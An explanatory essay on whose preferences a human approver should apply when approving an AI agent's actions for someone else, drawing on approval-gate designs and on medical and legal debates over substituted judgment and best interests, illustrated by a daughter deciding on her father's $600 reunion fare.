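# Whose preferences should a human approver apply when approving an AI agent's actions for someone else?

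## Approving an AI agent's actions for another person

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as booking a flight, paying a bill or cancelling an order. A chatbot would only explain how to do these things. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, so developers commonly make the agent stop before a consequential step and wait for a human to approve or reject it.

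The person asked to approve an AI agent's action is usually the one the agent works for, and she can consult her own wishes. But the request may also go to a daughter whose father uses the agent, or to a clerk handling a customer's order, and it is much less obvious how they should decide. The daughter's preferences may differ from her father's, and what he wants may not be good for him. Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued over versions of this problem for decades, mostly about patients who could no longer speak for themselves.

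### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a yes or no before acting. The agent proposes an action, and the approver reads a description of it and answers. The agent then goes ahead, stops or tries another way.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, illustrates the approval process with a customer-support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When a cancellation request comes in, the model can still call the tool, but the software pauses the run and records the call as pending instead of carrying it out. A person (or an automatic policy) approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes where it stopped.

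According to OpenAI's reference pages, a developer can attach a message to a refusal, which is sent back to the model. A message such as "too expensive" might lead the model to search for a cheaper fare, whereas a refusal alone would give no reason. One setting also extends an approval beyond the action on the screen to later uses of the same tool in that run.

Whoever builds the approval gate decides how much the approver learns before answering. In the guide's sample code, the approver sees only the name of the tool, not the order number or the customer's reasons. Nobody would ship this teaching example as it stands, but a real approver also sees only what a developer chose to display, and that may leave out the alternatives the agent passed over.

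A developer can store a paused run and resume it later, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a similar way of holding work until someone decides. But prices can change and due dates can pass in the meantime, so leaving a request unanswered has consequences, much as refusing it does.

Approval gates are now common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found approval during operation in 15 of them. They also argue that people cannot be designed out of the process, because a second model checking the first can only infer what the user wants, while the user can say so directly. This is a good argument when the approver is the user, but a much weaker one when the approver is the user's daughter, because she is also inferring. She may infer better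 than a model does, but that should be tested rather than assumed because she is human.

### Agent, principal, approver

The agent is the AI system. The principal is the person the agent acts for, who bears the main consequences. The approver is the human who allows or refuses what the agent proposes.

In law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for a principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, states, "An AI agent is not an agent in law". A daughter who approves her father's bookings is closer to being an agent in the legal sense than the software is. It is safer to keep "agent" for the software and call her the approver.

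Designers have mostly not planned for one person approving an agent's actions for another. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. They identified 118 distinct cases of risk, only 32 of which had a remedy that anyone had built or tested. They also ask whether an approval is valid for the principal in whose name the agent acts. In one workflow they cover, an invalid approval carried through to a booking, and they found no safeguard shown to reliably prevent this.

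Payment companies are working on part of the problem. Fortune (2026) describes records that would identify which user account approved a task, which agent received the authority, and within what limits (for example, search for fifteen minutes and buy nothing). Such a record helps establish what someone authorised, but if a father and daughter share an account, it will not show which of them approved the task. A valid approval can also be a bad one, and establishing who may approve a task does not settle what that person should consider when deciding.

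Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes agents that are "loyal by design" and put the consumer's interests first. Even if a perfectly loyal agent proposes exactly what its principal wants, an approver with different preferences can still reject the proposal.

### Where the approver is someone else

The split between the approver and the person the agent acts for comes most naturally in care for older people. Nearly 23 million working Americans now look after an older adult, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Stepping Up to Care for the Elderly* (2026), and agents have begun to take over some of the reminders and coordination. Some banks already offer a relative view-only access to an account, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. An approver has more power, since she can also stop a payment.

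Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, offer the most careful design of such a gate. The agent needs no approval to log a routine event or deliver a reminder the person has already consented to. It needs a named human's approval to share a summary or start a professional review, and it cannot alter medication at all. Each approval records who gave it, in what role, for what scope and until when. A relative does not gain authority just by being available, and the system must block family contact if the person has withdrawn consent to it. The design passed all 18 of its scripted tests. The tests used simulated tools and no patient data, so they show that the software follows its own rules but do not yet show how it affects anyone's care.

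Other systems involve the relative without requiring them to approve every action. In *AI-Care*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease, many of whose adult children help from a distance. The person can add a calendar entry by asking, and the caregiver can later review the log and make changes. Facts about allergies and medication are kept in a separate store that the caregiver controls and the conversation cannot alter. Only four people tried the assistant, on a few set tasks.

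There is a further complication when a relative does the talking. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) 

tests AI models as medical advisers in conversations where an adult child asks about an older adult, or a parent about a child. The patient's case stays fixed while the caregiver's message varies, which makes it possible to see whether the advice follows the patient or the person typing. An approver who discusses a proposal with the agent before answering is in the same position as that caregiver.

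Parents routinely approve things on their children's behalf, and did so before AI agents existed. Apple's *Turn on Ask to Buy for Family Sharing purchases on Mac* describes a setting that requires approval for purchases. In the United States, a family organiser can turn it on for anyone under 18, and it is on by default for children under 13. Apple does not offer it for adults. AI products use a looser form of this arrangement. Google requires a parent to enable its Gemini assistant before a child under 13 can use it, and OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* lets parents link their accounts with their teenagers' and set limits. Without an approval step, a child can place an order before a parent knows about it. In Tom's Guide's *My kids bought 'Extreme Fart Extension' for Alexa*, the parent learned of the order by hearing the Alexa+ assistant announce it from another room.

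The third setting is business. DBOS, which makes software for workflows that must survive interruptions, gives the example of a refund agent that emails an administrator whenever an order exceeds a set cost, then waits for them to click approve or reject. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, describes the same practice for large refunds in *What Is Human-in-the-Loop?* It is a little less clear here who the principal is. If the agent cancels an order, the customer bears most of the consequences and looks like the principal. But if it pays a refund, the business is spending its own money, which the administrator has good reason to protect. *Approval Workflows for AI Support Agents*, from another vendor, Giga, makes a useful distinction between the customer confirming that the details are right and the business deciding whether to give the refund.

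An approver's own stake is sometimes legitimate. A parent is responsible for the child and often pays, and a business may protect its own money. The hard case is an approver with no such claim.

### The father, the daughter and the $600 fare

In a hypothetical case, a father uses an agent to book his travel and pay his bills. He has full capacity, meaning that he can understand and make these decisions. He is away for a week and has asked his daughter to approve the agent's actions until he returns. The agent proposes a non-refundable $600 fare to a reunion. If she refuses and he wanted to go, the fare will later cost $300 more. He has not told her whether he intends to go, and she thinks the trip is a waste.

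People do hand over tasks like this one. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI and found them more willing to delegate travel and communication than health matters. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while a human kept the final say. The father has arranged this, but for a week his daughter has the final say.

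If she approves and he doesn't want to go, he loses $600. If she refuses and he does want to go, he pays $900 for a $600 seat, a loss of $300. If *p* is the probability that he wants to go, the expected loss is $600 × (1 − *p*) from approving and $300 × *p* from refusing. These are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so on money alone, she should approve only if she is more than two-thirds sure that he wants the trip. This calculation assumes that he would still travel at the higher price. It also assumes that his wishes are what matter, which is itself in dispute.

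She might go by any of the following:

- **Her own preference.** She thinks the trip a waste, so she refuses.
- **His likely choice.** She asks what he would say if the request had reached him, the standard that medicine and law call substituted judgment.
- **His interests.** She asks whether the trip would be good for him, whatever he would say, which is the best-interests standard.
- **His earlier instructions.** She looks for a standing instruction, a rule he set beforehand, such as "never book anything non-refundable without asking me".
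- **The limits of what he authorised.** She checks that the booking falls within the agent's permission and, if it does, lets it through without judging the trip.
- **Asking him.** She sends a message and holds the request until he replies.

Hardly anyone would defend the first as a principle when the money and the week are his, but it belongs on the list because it is the one preference she knows without having to find out. The others can conflict with one another. A man who always goes to reunions and always comes home miserable would probably choose to buy the fare, even though the trip might do him no good, and a spending limit of $500 would rule out the fare whatever he would choose and whether or not the trip would be good for him.

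### What carries over from medicine

Medicine has the richest evidence on deciding for others because its patients sometimes cannot decide for themselves. When a patient is unconscious, treatment often cannot wait, so a surrogate, usually a relative, has to choose. Courts had to set a standard for surrogates to follow. Researchers could then present the same hypothetical illness to a healthy person and to the relative who would one day decide for them, and compare the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox ranking of standards, which puts the patient's own written instructions first, then substituted judgment, and best interests only when too little is known about the patient's wishes.

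The daughter is not a surrogate, however, mainly because her father can make the decision himself. Doctors turn to a surrogate only when the patient cannot decide, so the orthodox ranking does not include asking the patient. The daughter is acting to save her father trouble, and although he is somewhere else, she could text him instead of reconstructing his wishes.

This difference is smaller in dementia care, but it remains. Capacity is specific to each decision, as Medda and Gong stress in describing the law of England and Wales, and it can come and go. Someone who can no longer weigh up a change of medication may still be able to say whether he wants to see his old classmates.

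The approver also has a narrower job than a surrogate, who can ask the doctor about other options, including doing nothing, and choose among them. The daughter can only approve or reject one fare. If she rejects it, she has not chosen a cheaper flight or a weekend at home, because what follows depends on what the agent tries next. This is a difference of degree, since doctors often present a single recommendation too. The agent's proposal may also be evidence of what her father wants. It is strong evidence that he wants to go if he told the agent to watch fares for the reunion, but weak evidence if the agent found an invitation in his inbox and inferred that he did. She can't tell which happened from a description that gives only the destination and the price.

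Surrogates typically face a few grave decisions, while someone approving an agent's actions may face many small ones. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can set off dozens of approval prompts, and they compare these to browser security warnings, more than 90 per cent of which users click through without reading. A father's bills will not need approval that often, but nobody is going to reconstruct his values over a $12 subscription renewal. If a standard requires this every time, approvers will in practice say yes without thinking.

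Someone who approves small, repeated decisions can learn from her mistakes. When the father comes home, he can tell his daughter that she was wrong about the reunion, and she can do better next time. A surrogate who decides at the end of a patient's life never hears whether she got it right. Studies of medical surrogates may therefore understate how well an approver could come to know her principal's wishes. However, they may also overstate her accuracy, since a relative answering a researcher's questions about life support is probably paying closer attention than a daughter approving an electricity bill on her phone.

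## The view that the approver should decide as the principal would

The daughter thinks the reunion is a waste of money. Under substituted judgment, her opinion doesn't count, and she should give the answer her father would have given if the request had reached him. In *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision-Making*, Toomey (2024) raises the natural objection to the medical version of this standard, that the decision a person would have made may be a very bad one. If it is, it is unclear why anyone should help carry it out.

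Defenders start with patients who can still decide. Doctors are not allowed to treat an adult who understands a treatment and refuses it, even if the refusal is foolish. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, find it hard to believe that everyone should defer to a patient until the patient loses consciousness and may then ignore the patient's preferences and values. On this view, losing consciousness gives nobody else a better claim to run the patient's life, so what the patient would want should still outrank what the doctor wants, provided that someone can work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives much the same reasoning for the orthodox ranking. Respect for autonomy comes before doing people good while they can choose, so it should still come first when they no longer can, and reconstructing their choice is the way to show that respect.

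This view suits the father quite well, because the money, the week and the old classmates are his. If his daughter refuses because she finds reunions pointless, she is running his life according to her own taste, and her good intentions make little difference.

### From lunatics' estates to life support

The standard began in early nineteenth-century England, where courts could spend the property of someone who had lost mental capacity only for that person's own benefit. As Phillips and Wendler explain, in *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815) this rule would have blocked payments to needy relatives, even where the owner would clearly have wanted to help them. The courts allowed such payments by considering what the owner would have wanted.

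Linus Broström, a Swedish medical ethicist, writes in his thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), that judges then sometimes considered what any reasonable "lunatic" would do with surplus income, and sometimes what this particular one would have done. Under the general question, any request that sounded reasonable could pass with little further evidence, while the particular question required proof about the individual and left less room for abuse. Courts later extended substituted judgment to people who had never had capacity, about whom no such proof could exist, and from there to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment.

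Karen Ann Quinlan's case made the medical version famous. She stopped breathing, and the lack of oxygen left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents wanted the ventilator removed. The New Jersey Supreme Court held unanimously in *In Re Quinlan* (1976) that her right to privacy covered a decision to let such an existence end, and that her guardian could assert this right for her. Her family was to give its best judgment of whether she would have exercised it. Five years later, in *In Re Grady*, a case about sterilisation, the same court described the attempt to preserve a person's freedom by letting others make a deeply personal decision for her as a "disturbing paradox".

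The paradox is sharper in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Joseph Saikewicz lived in a state institution, had a profound intellectual disability and was dying of leukaemia. The court held that he had the same right as anyone else to refuse life-prolonging treatment, and that a judge should determine what he would decide if he were competent but took his actual incompetence into account. Saikewicz had never made a decision of this kind, so the judge had very little from which to infer his choice. Phillips and Wendler report that the wording in *Saikewicz* nevertheless became the usual statement of the standard, although other courts had described the standard as a way of promoting the patient's best interests.

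Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash, and her parents asked for her tube feeding to be stopped. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Missouri could require this proof, and that the Constitution did not oblige a state to accept the family's judgment instead. The case therefore supports substituted judgment less strongly than its fame suggests, because it allows a state to care about what the patient would have wanted and still distrust the people who say they know.

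The daughter has to decide whether her honest impression of her father is enough to approve a $600 fare, or whether she needs something he actually said. *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* disagree on a more serious version of this question. She doesn't need the level of proof a court would require for a decision this small.

### Which father should she imagine?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper mainly about children's treatment, splits substituted judgment into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they had the capacity to decide. The claim is that the surrogate should act on the answer. The daughter could be sure that her father would buy the ticket and still doubt that she should decide as he would. She could also accept that she should follow his choice but have no idea what it would be.

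Most critics have questioned how anyone could know what the principal would decide, with some reason, since relatives mispredict patients' choices in about a third of cases. In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) found a more basic problem, which is that the question "What would she decide if she had capacity?" is incomplete. It doesn't specify how much capacity to imagine, what the patient believes and values, or what is going on around her as she decides, and changing any of these may change the answer.

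In *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, Stout considers several proposals for which version of the patient a surrogate should imagine making the decision. One is the patient at the last moment she had capacity, but many people decline slowly, and their last competent decisions may be among their worst. Going back to before the decline, or to the height of her powers, means choosing a year, and whatever was happening that year would affect the answer. The surrogate could instead look for the decision most characteristic of the patient, but a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life might characteristically have failed to decide. The remaining options are a blend of the patient's better moments, or a patient with ideal judgment in ideal conditions. Neither version ever existed, so it is hard to see how following its decisions would respect the actual patient.

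An older puzzle looks similar but is much easier to solve. Edward Wierenga pointed out that if the patient had capacity, she often wouldn't be ill, and so would have no reason to consent to treatment. Deborah Barnbaum replied that we can imagine the patient in a situation where she can consent, but apply her consent to what happens in her actual situation. This solves the logical problem, but *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* objects that such repairs, as developed so far, rest on too little understanding of why people cared about the patient's choice. The objection seems right, because we can't decide which imaginary patient to consult without knowing why we are consulting her.

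This affects the daughter less than one might expect. Her father has capacity this week, and asking what he would answer if the request reached him now fixes his age, his values and most of his beliefs, so she doesn't have to choose between his preferences at forty and at seventy.

The remaining cases mostly concern information and attention. Suppose the approver knows that the principal's closest friend from school has dropped out, but the principal hasn't heard. It would be perverse for her to buy the ticket because he, not knowing this, would have said yes. Or suppose he would have glanced at the request in a taxi and tapped yes without reading it. Taken literally, the standard would then require her to approve almost anything. Phillips and Wendler answer the medical equivalent well by arguing that a surrogate shows no respect for a patient by copying the mistake he would have made about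 the risks.

So she has to correct her father's judgment a little, and it is hard to know when to stop. If he were fully informed about how dull the evening would be, he might agree with her that the trip is a waste, but by then she would be attributing her own opinion to him. A reasonable limit would be to correct for facts he would obviously want to know and for slips he would himself call slips, and to leave his tastes alone. That limit is imprecise, but it does rule out correcting his views until they match hers.

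### Looking behind the choice to the values

Phillips and Wendler propose a larger revision, the endorsed life approach, under which the surrogate should choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued. Guessing what the patient would choose is then a good rule of thumb, because people usually choose in line with their values, but it fails when they don't.

Their example is an unconscious patient who needs intravenous antibiotics and who always refused needles. If she believed on religious grounds that injections violate something sacred, her surrogate has a strong reason to decline the antibiotics. But if she was afraid of needles, thought the fear was baseless and regretted never overcoming it, her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to decline now, even though she would have said no herself.

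On this approach, the daughter needs to know why her father would say yes or no. If he turns down most trips because he likes his garden and dislikes spending, she should refuse the fare. If he turns them down because flying frightens him, and he has said more than once that he wished he'd gone to the last reunion, she should approve it, even though she expects he would have refused.

The approach also helps with small decisions. People's values often leave a choice open, such as which of five favourite restaurants to visit. Phillips and Wendler see no value in working out which socks a patient who can't choose would have picked. Most of the actions an agent submits for approval are closer to choosing socks than to deciding about a ventilator. The daughter could let a $12 subscription renew because renewing fits her father's life about as well as cancelling does, and she doesn't need to work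 out which he would have chosen.

Here, though, the father's capacity matters. Phillips and Wendler distinguish two meanings of respect for autonomy. One is helping a person's life go according to his own plans and values, which others can still do after he falls unconscious. The other, which they call respect for liberty, is leaving a competent adult's decisions alone, even when they are unwise or don't fit his own values. They designed the endorsed life approach for patients who can no longer make decisions for others to respect. The father still makes decisions. If he has told the agent that he wants an aisle seat, he should get one, even though his idea of a good life doesn't depend on it. And if he is frightened of flying and has decided to stay at home, a daughter who sends him anyway because he wishes he were the kind of man who would go is interfering with a decision that is his to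 make.

Stout objects for a different reason, which is that telling the daughter to promote the life her father valued doesn't help her much when his values conflict, as his loyalty to old friends and his thrift may. Phillips and Wendler could reply that either answer is then acceptable. Stout wants a decision and proposes the mixed judgment standard, under which the surrogate uses their own judgment to apply the patient's values, asking, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?"

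Stout divides the labour this way because Stout thinks values are fairly easy to learn and decision-making is not. A person's values last, and they show in what he does over the years. How he gets from them to a particular decision is hidden, so Stout would have surrogates stop trying to reproduce it. In the paper's main case, Phil is a retired philosopher who has lived for his family and for the life of the mind. Late in life he becomes so anxious that minor decisions frighten him. A stroke then leaves him permanently unconscious on a respirator. If his daughter asks what Phil would have chosen, she gets two answers, because the younger Phil would have wanted the respirator off and the older Phil would have found the decision too daunting to make. If she instead imagines caring about what he cared about and then thinks the decision through herself, she decides to stop the treatment.

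Stout supports this with the philosopher Gary Watson's account of free action, on which people act freely when their motivation agrees with what they judge worthwhile. An unconscious patient can no longer be motivated to act, so the surrogate supplies her own motivation to act on the patient's values. Stout concedes that the result is not strictly the patient's autonomy but something the two of them share, and coins the word "dyonomous" for it.

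But people differ in large part because they weigh the same values differently. Two men may both value friendship and thrift, and one of them always buys the ticket. If the father's daughter is cautious with money, she can sincerely adopt both of his values, weigh them as a cautious person would, and refuse. She has then applied her own preference and is unlikely to notice. Stout could say that nothing better was available with Phil, and that may be true. But the other daughter has watched her father for decades. If she knows that he always buys the ticket, she has evidence of how he weighs his values, which is the step Stout treats as hidden, and it would be strange to ignore it.

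### A choice he is disposed to make

Medical writers mostly have dying patients in mind. Andersson and Johansson's *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account* concentrates on adults who are unconscious but will wake up if doctors care for them. Their situation is a little closer to that of a father who will be home on Sunday.

Andersson and Johansson begin by asking how an unconscious person can have interests. The answer they find least puzzling is the philosopher Hawkins's view that something is good for a person only if she responds positively to it, or would if she were aware of it. The weightier kind of interests involves reflecting on one's life as a whole, and they argue that anyone who would have such interests if conscious would also be able to make choices. So it makes sense to speak of the choices an unconscious person is disposed to make. Her past choices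 are only evidence of these dispositions, so the account can cover newborns, who have no past choices, as long as they will one day be able to choose. It would not have helped the court decide for Saikewicz, because he would never be able to choose.

For the daughter, this means that she doesn't have to follow her father's past choices. He may have skipped the last three reunions and still be disposed to go to the fiftieth. It also suggests that she picture him finding out what she did. Broström mentions a related idea, that a surrogate should make the decision the patient will later ratify. This idea is attractive because the father can actually give a verdict, but her decision may influence it. He may talk himself into looking forward to the trip if he comes home to a ticket, and feel relieved if he doesn't, so he could honestly ratify either decision.

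Beyond that, the account gives her little guidance. Andersson and Johansson distinguish the claim that a person has such dispositions from the claim that anyone can know what they are, and they argue only for the first. The daughter already knew that her father was disposed to choose something, and her difficulty is knowing what.

### Does every likely choice deserve the same weight?

The philosopher Daniel Brudney has argued against the moral half of the standard. His earlier view, which Phillips and Wendler discuss, was that asking what a patient would choose preserves the coherence of the patient's life but not self-determination, since the patient is no longer determining anything. He thought coherence mattered but was easier to override, so the patient's interests or the family's might sometimes outweigh it. Phillips and Wendler answered with the example of a man who loved his family,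 lost his temper with them whenever he had medical decisions to make, and always apologised later. They saw very little value in continuing that pattern on his behalf once he couldn't continue it himself.

*Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses what Brudney's 2025 article calls the paradigm case mistake. In its account, the paradigm is a devout, lifelong Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a blood transfusion. A recent convert who isn't especially devout and has already belonged to several faiths would refuse too. Surrogates who apply the standard in the usual way give both refusals the same weight, and Brudney thinks they shouldn't. In his view, how much a likely choice matters depends on how steady the person's values have been over time, how well they fit together, how far the person has reflected on them and affirmed them, and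 how committed the person is to them. The likely choice comes close to settling the matter if the person scores highly on all four, but may count for rather little if the person scores low.

The daughter might be 80 per cent sure that her father would go to the reunion, whether he has organised it for forty years or answered the invitation with "might be fun". Under the break-even calculation, with its threshold of two-thirds, she would approve the fare in both cases. Brudney's argument would let her give more weight to other considerations, such as her father's health or bank balance, in the second case, because the reunion seems to matter less to him.

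According to Moore and colleagues, some published replies to Brudney insisted even more strongly on finding out what the patient would have wanted and complying with it. Sulmasy and Snyder warned against false accuracy and false certainty. Only Lantos fully took up Brudney's point that many bedside decisions involve uncertainty that discussing values beforehand can't remove. Moore and colleagues largely agree with Brudney and highlight his uncomfortable suggestion that clinicians sometimes ask what the patient would have said because having an answer makes things easier for the staff or the family. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, also builds on authenticity but, unlike Brudney, concludes that it favours substituted judgment in every case.

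Brudney's argument is persuasive about patients who can no longer choose, but much less so about a man who still can. A grown man is entitled to whims, and nobody checks whether his wish for a concert ticket is steady, coherent and well considered before letting him buy one. If the second father wants to go because it might be fun, that is reason enough. Brudney's four tests can help the daughter judge how far to trust her own guess, since a lifelong commitment is easier to predict than a whim.

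### Whether a correct guess respects him

Suppose the approver correctly guesses that the principal would have agreed to buy a ticket, so she approves the purchase and the ticket arrives. The principal still didn't choose anything, so it is doubtful that she has respected his autonomy.

In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) ask whether each of the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices still applies when the choice is hypothetical. People enjoy choosing for themselves, but an unconscious patient enjoys nothing, and the father can't enjoy choosing a purchase he hasn't heard about, even if he is later pleased that his daughter knows him so well. Parents let children choose so that they learn how, which is irrelevant here. People tend to be the best judges of their own interests, but that is a reason to let them use their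 own knowledge, which the surrogate may not have. People also take responsibility for what they choose, but nobody could hold the father responsible for a purchase merely because he would have made it. Stephen Darwall grounds autonomy in the authority of free and rational people to demand that others respect their choices. When a patient can no longer make such demands, this authority can't be the reason for following a reconstruction of what the patient would choose.

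Even if choosing for oneself is good in itself, Broström and Johansson doubt that correctly guessing what someone would choose is a slightly inferior version of the same good. Something close to a valuable thing may have no value at all, as with singing that is almost in tune. They also point out that when a competent person could decide for himself, deciding for him usually seems paternalistic, even if the decision matches the one he would have made. That makes a correct guess look more like the opposite of respect than a weaker form of it.

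Broström and Johansson claim only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have a conclusive argument, and they may concede too little on one point. The father knows what his knees can take on a long flight and which classmates he can tolerate for a weekend. His past choices reflect some of that knowledge, so a daughter who tries to choose as he would is using it. They suggest something similar as an alternative justification. A surrogate's decision might be good because it serves the patient's interests, and asking what the patient would choose might be a practical way to keep surrogates from applying their own preferences. They also compare substituted judgment to choosing a funeral hymn because the dead person would have liked it, which honours that person without giving them any control.

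If the point is to honour someone, precision matters less, and it might be enough to avoid a decision he would never have made. Broström goes further in his thesis and argues that a surrogate who judges with proper respect does no moral harm merely by getting the judgment wrong. This is easier to accept about a hymn than about $600, because a father who didn't want to go would want his money back, however respectfully his daughter spent it. Broström himself says his view is more plausible for patients in a persistent vegetative state than for patients who will recover their capacity to make decisions, and the father never lost that capacity.

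A simpler way to connect the daughter's guess with her father's autonomy is to start from the one real choice he made, which was to ask her to approve things while he was away. If he meant "answer as I would", then she is following an actual instruction when she does so, and no theory of hypothetical consent is needed. But "can you approve things till Sunday?" doesn't specify how she should decide. He may have picked her because she thinks like him, or because she is better with money than he is. Substituted judgment is therefore best justified when he asked for it, and is at most a sensible default when his request was vague.

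### When the principal is only away

The standard may be stronger or weaker when the principal has capacity and is merely absent, depending on what the standard is for. Broström distinguishes standards for judging whether a decision was good from standards people use to make the decision, and the father's absence affects the two differently.

Substituted judgment is a stronger measure here than in a hospital because the father has current opinions, will pay for the result, and can say on Sunday whether his daughter got it right. She has to imagine a situation only slightly different from the real one. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the standard is often seen as a way of respecting a patient's former autonomy, but the father is still autonomous.

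Predicting what the principal would decide is less useful when the principal is available, because the approver could get the actual decision instead of a guess. Stout considers whether doctors who know a competent patient's values could simply act on them, and rejects the idea as "a step too far" because making the decision is itself a large part of autonomy. Phillips and Wendler would presumably agree, given what they write about liberty. Neither paper is about people who have asked for help, and that difference matters. A woman who orders her husband's dinner while he parks the car isn't being paternalistic if he told her to go ahead, but she should let him order once he is at the table.

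To decide as the father would, his daughter also has to consider that he might not have answered yes or no. He might have called a classmate to find out who else was going before accepting the $600 fare, told the agent to look for a refundable ticket, or slept on it. An approval gate has no button for any of these, but she can come close by refusing with a message about refundable fares or by leaving the request open for the evening. If she turns his "let me think about it" into a plain refusal, she hasn't decided as he would. If the fare expires tonight while he is on a plane, she has to guess whether he would rather risk paying an extra $300 so that he can make up his own mind, which is slightly different from guessing whether he wants to go.

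## The view that the approver should serve the principal's interests

Under the best interests standard, a daughter approving a trip for her father asks whether it would be good for him. What he would choose is relevant but not decisive, because people often choose things that are bad for them. Even if she predicts his choice correctly, he may have a miserable weekend. The standard rests on beneficence, the principle that we should do people good.

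When looking after things for a friend, most of us act in the friend's interests. Someone who finds a leaking pipe while feeding a friend's cat calls a plumber, without considering that the friend puts off every repair and would probably have left this one until spring.

### Good for anyone, or good for him

To judge a patient's best interests, courts and doctors have traditionally asked what a reasonable person would want in the patient's circumstances. They have focused on things nearly everyone values, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities. They mainly used this standard when they knew little about the patient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It suits a clerk approving a stranger's order, since she can safely assume that he doesn't want to pay $40 to ship a $15 lamp.

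The reasonable-person standard is nearly useless to the daughter. A reasonable person likes seeing old friends and also likes keeping $600, so she will probably conclude that a reasonable person would agree with her. She would do better to ask what would be good for her father in particular, given what he cares about. According to the encyclopedia, a best-interests judgment could in principle be "as nuanced and individual as the best theory of well-being dictates".

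The answer then depends partly on what makes a life go well. Andersson and Johansson discuss the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, which a person satisfies by enjoying something, and critical interests, which concern what makes his life genuinely better, such as close relationships. Even if the father finds an evening in a hotel function room dull, it may do a good deal for his critical interests if the other guests are the last people alive who knew him at seventeen. If the daughter's only argument is that he always comes home miserable, she has considered only his experiential interests.

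The more closely she attends to him as an individual, the more her reasoning resembles substituted judgment, because much of what is good for a person is getting what he values. She would gather the same evidence under either standard, but his likely choice would no longer be decisive, and she could override one of his values for the sake of the others. Suppose he always lends money to his brother, never gets it back, and has twice had to cancel a holiday with his grandchildren as a result. He minded cancelling far more than he would have minded refusing his brother. If the agent proposes another $2,000 transfer to the brother, substituted judgment in its usual form favours approval, since he always says yes, while individual best interests favours refusal because of his own priorities. Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life approach would probably favour refusal too, so the gap between the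 standards is quite narrow.

The individual version still has a weakness that substituted judgment partly avoids. Johnson and Cerminara, in *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2025), quote the law professor Thaddeus Pope, who says that applying best interests is "necessarily somewhat mediated by the surrogate's own values and attitudes". A daughter who thinks reunions are a waste will find it easy to believe that this one would be bad for her father. If she had predicted that he would refuse, he could tell her on Sunday that she was wrong. He would find it much harder to disprove her claim that going wouldn't have done him any good, particularly when her decision kept him from going.

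### People who have never had capacity

Some people, including young children and some adults with severe intellectual disabilities, have never been able to make the kind of decision in question. Many writers hold that best interests is the only standard available for such people, because they have made no autonomous choices from which to infer what they would choose. The Massachusetts court nevertheless applied substituted judgment to Joseph Saikewicz, and Andersson and Johansson would allow it for newborns, but neither offers a practical way to work out what such a person would choose.

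The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts best interests for people who have never had capacity but warns against assuming that only the generic version can apply to them. A child, or an adult with a mild intellectual disability, may be unable to weigh up a complicated treatment and still care deeply about particular people, or about painting or dancing. Two treatments may affect these attachments very differently, which a surrogate who considers only pain and life expectancy will miss. Only the generic version can apply to infants and to people with brain damage so severe that they have no point of view of this kind.

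Suppose a mother approves an agent's bookings for her adult son, who has an intellectual disability and has never managed money. The agent finds a cheap week at the seaside, which most people would enjoy. But he loves his Thursday railway club, and missing it distresses him for days, so she should refuse. She shouldn't approve everything he wants, though. If he wants to spend the whole month's allowance on a model locomotive and can't grasp that he would then have no money for the club, she should make sure he can still afford to go. The father in the reunion case understands what he would be giving up, so he is entitled to spend a month's money on a locomotive, and his daughter has no comparable reason to stop him.

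### How English law builds wishes into interests

In England and Wales, the best interests test applies to everyone who lacks capacity, including people who used to have it. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists what the decision-maker must do but doesn't define best interests. She must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, and can't decide merely from his age, appearance or condition. She must involve him in the decision as far as practicable. She must also consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything he wrote while he had capacity, and the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably have influenced him. Where practicable and appropriate, she must consult his carers and anyone he has named. If she does all this and reasonably believes that her decision is in his best interests,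 she has complied with the section, even if she turns out to be wrong.

Anyone who works through this list also carries out most of the steps of substituted judgment. Andersson and Johansson cite a report by Antal Szerletics that attributes this overlap to Parliament's decision to put financial decisions into the same framework as medical ones, which brought in substituted judgment. This fits the standard's origins in disputes over lunatics' estates. But according to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test is objective and differs from asking what the person would have wanted, and no factor on the list takes priority over the others.

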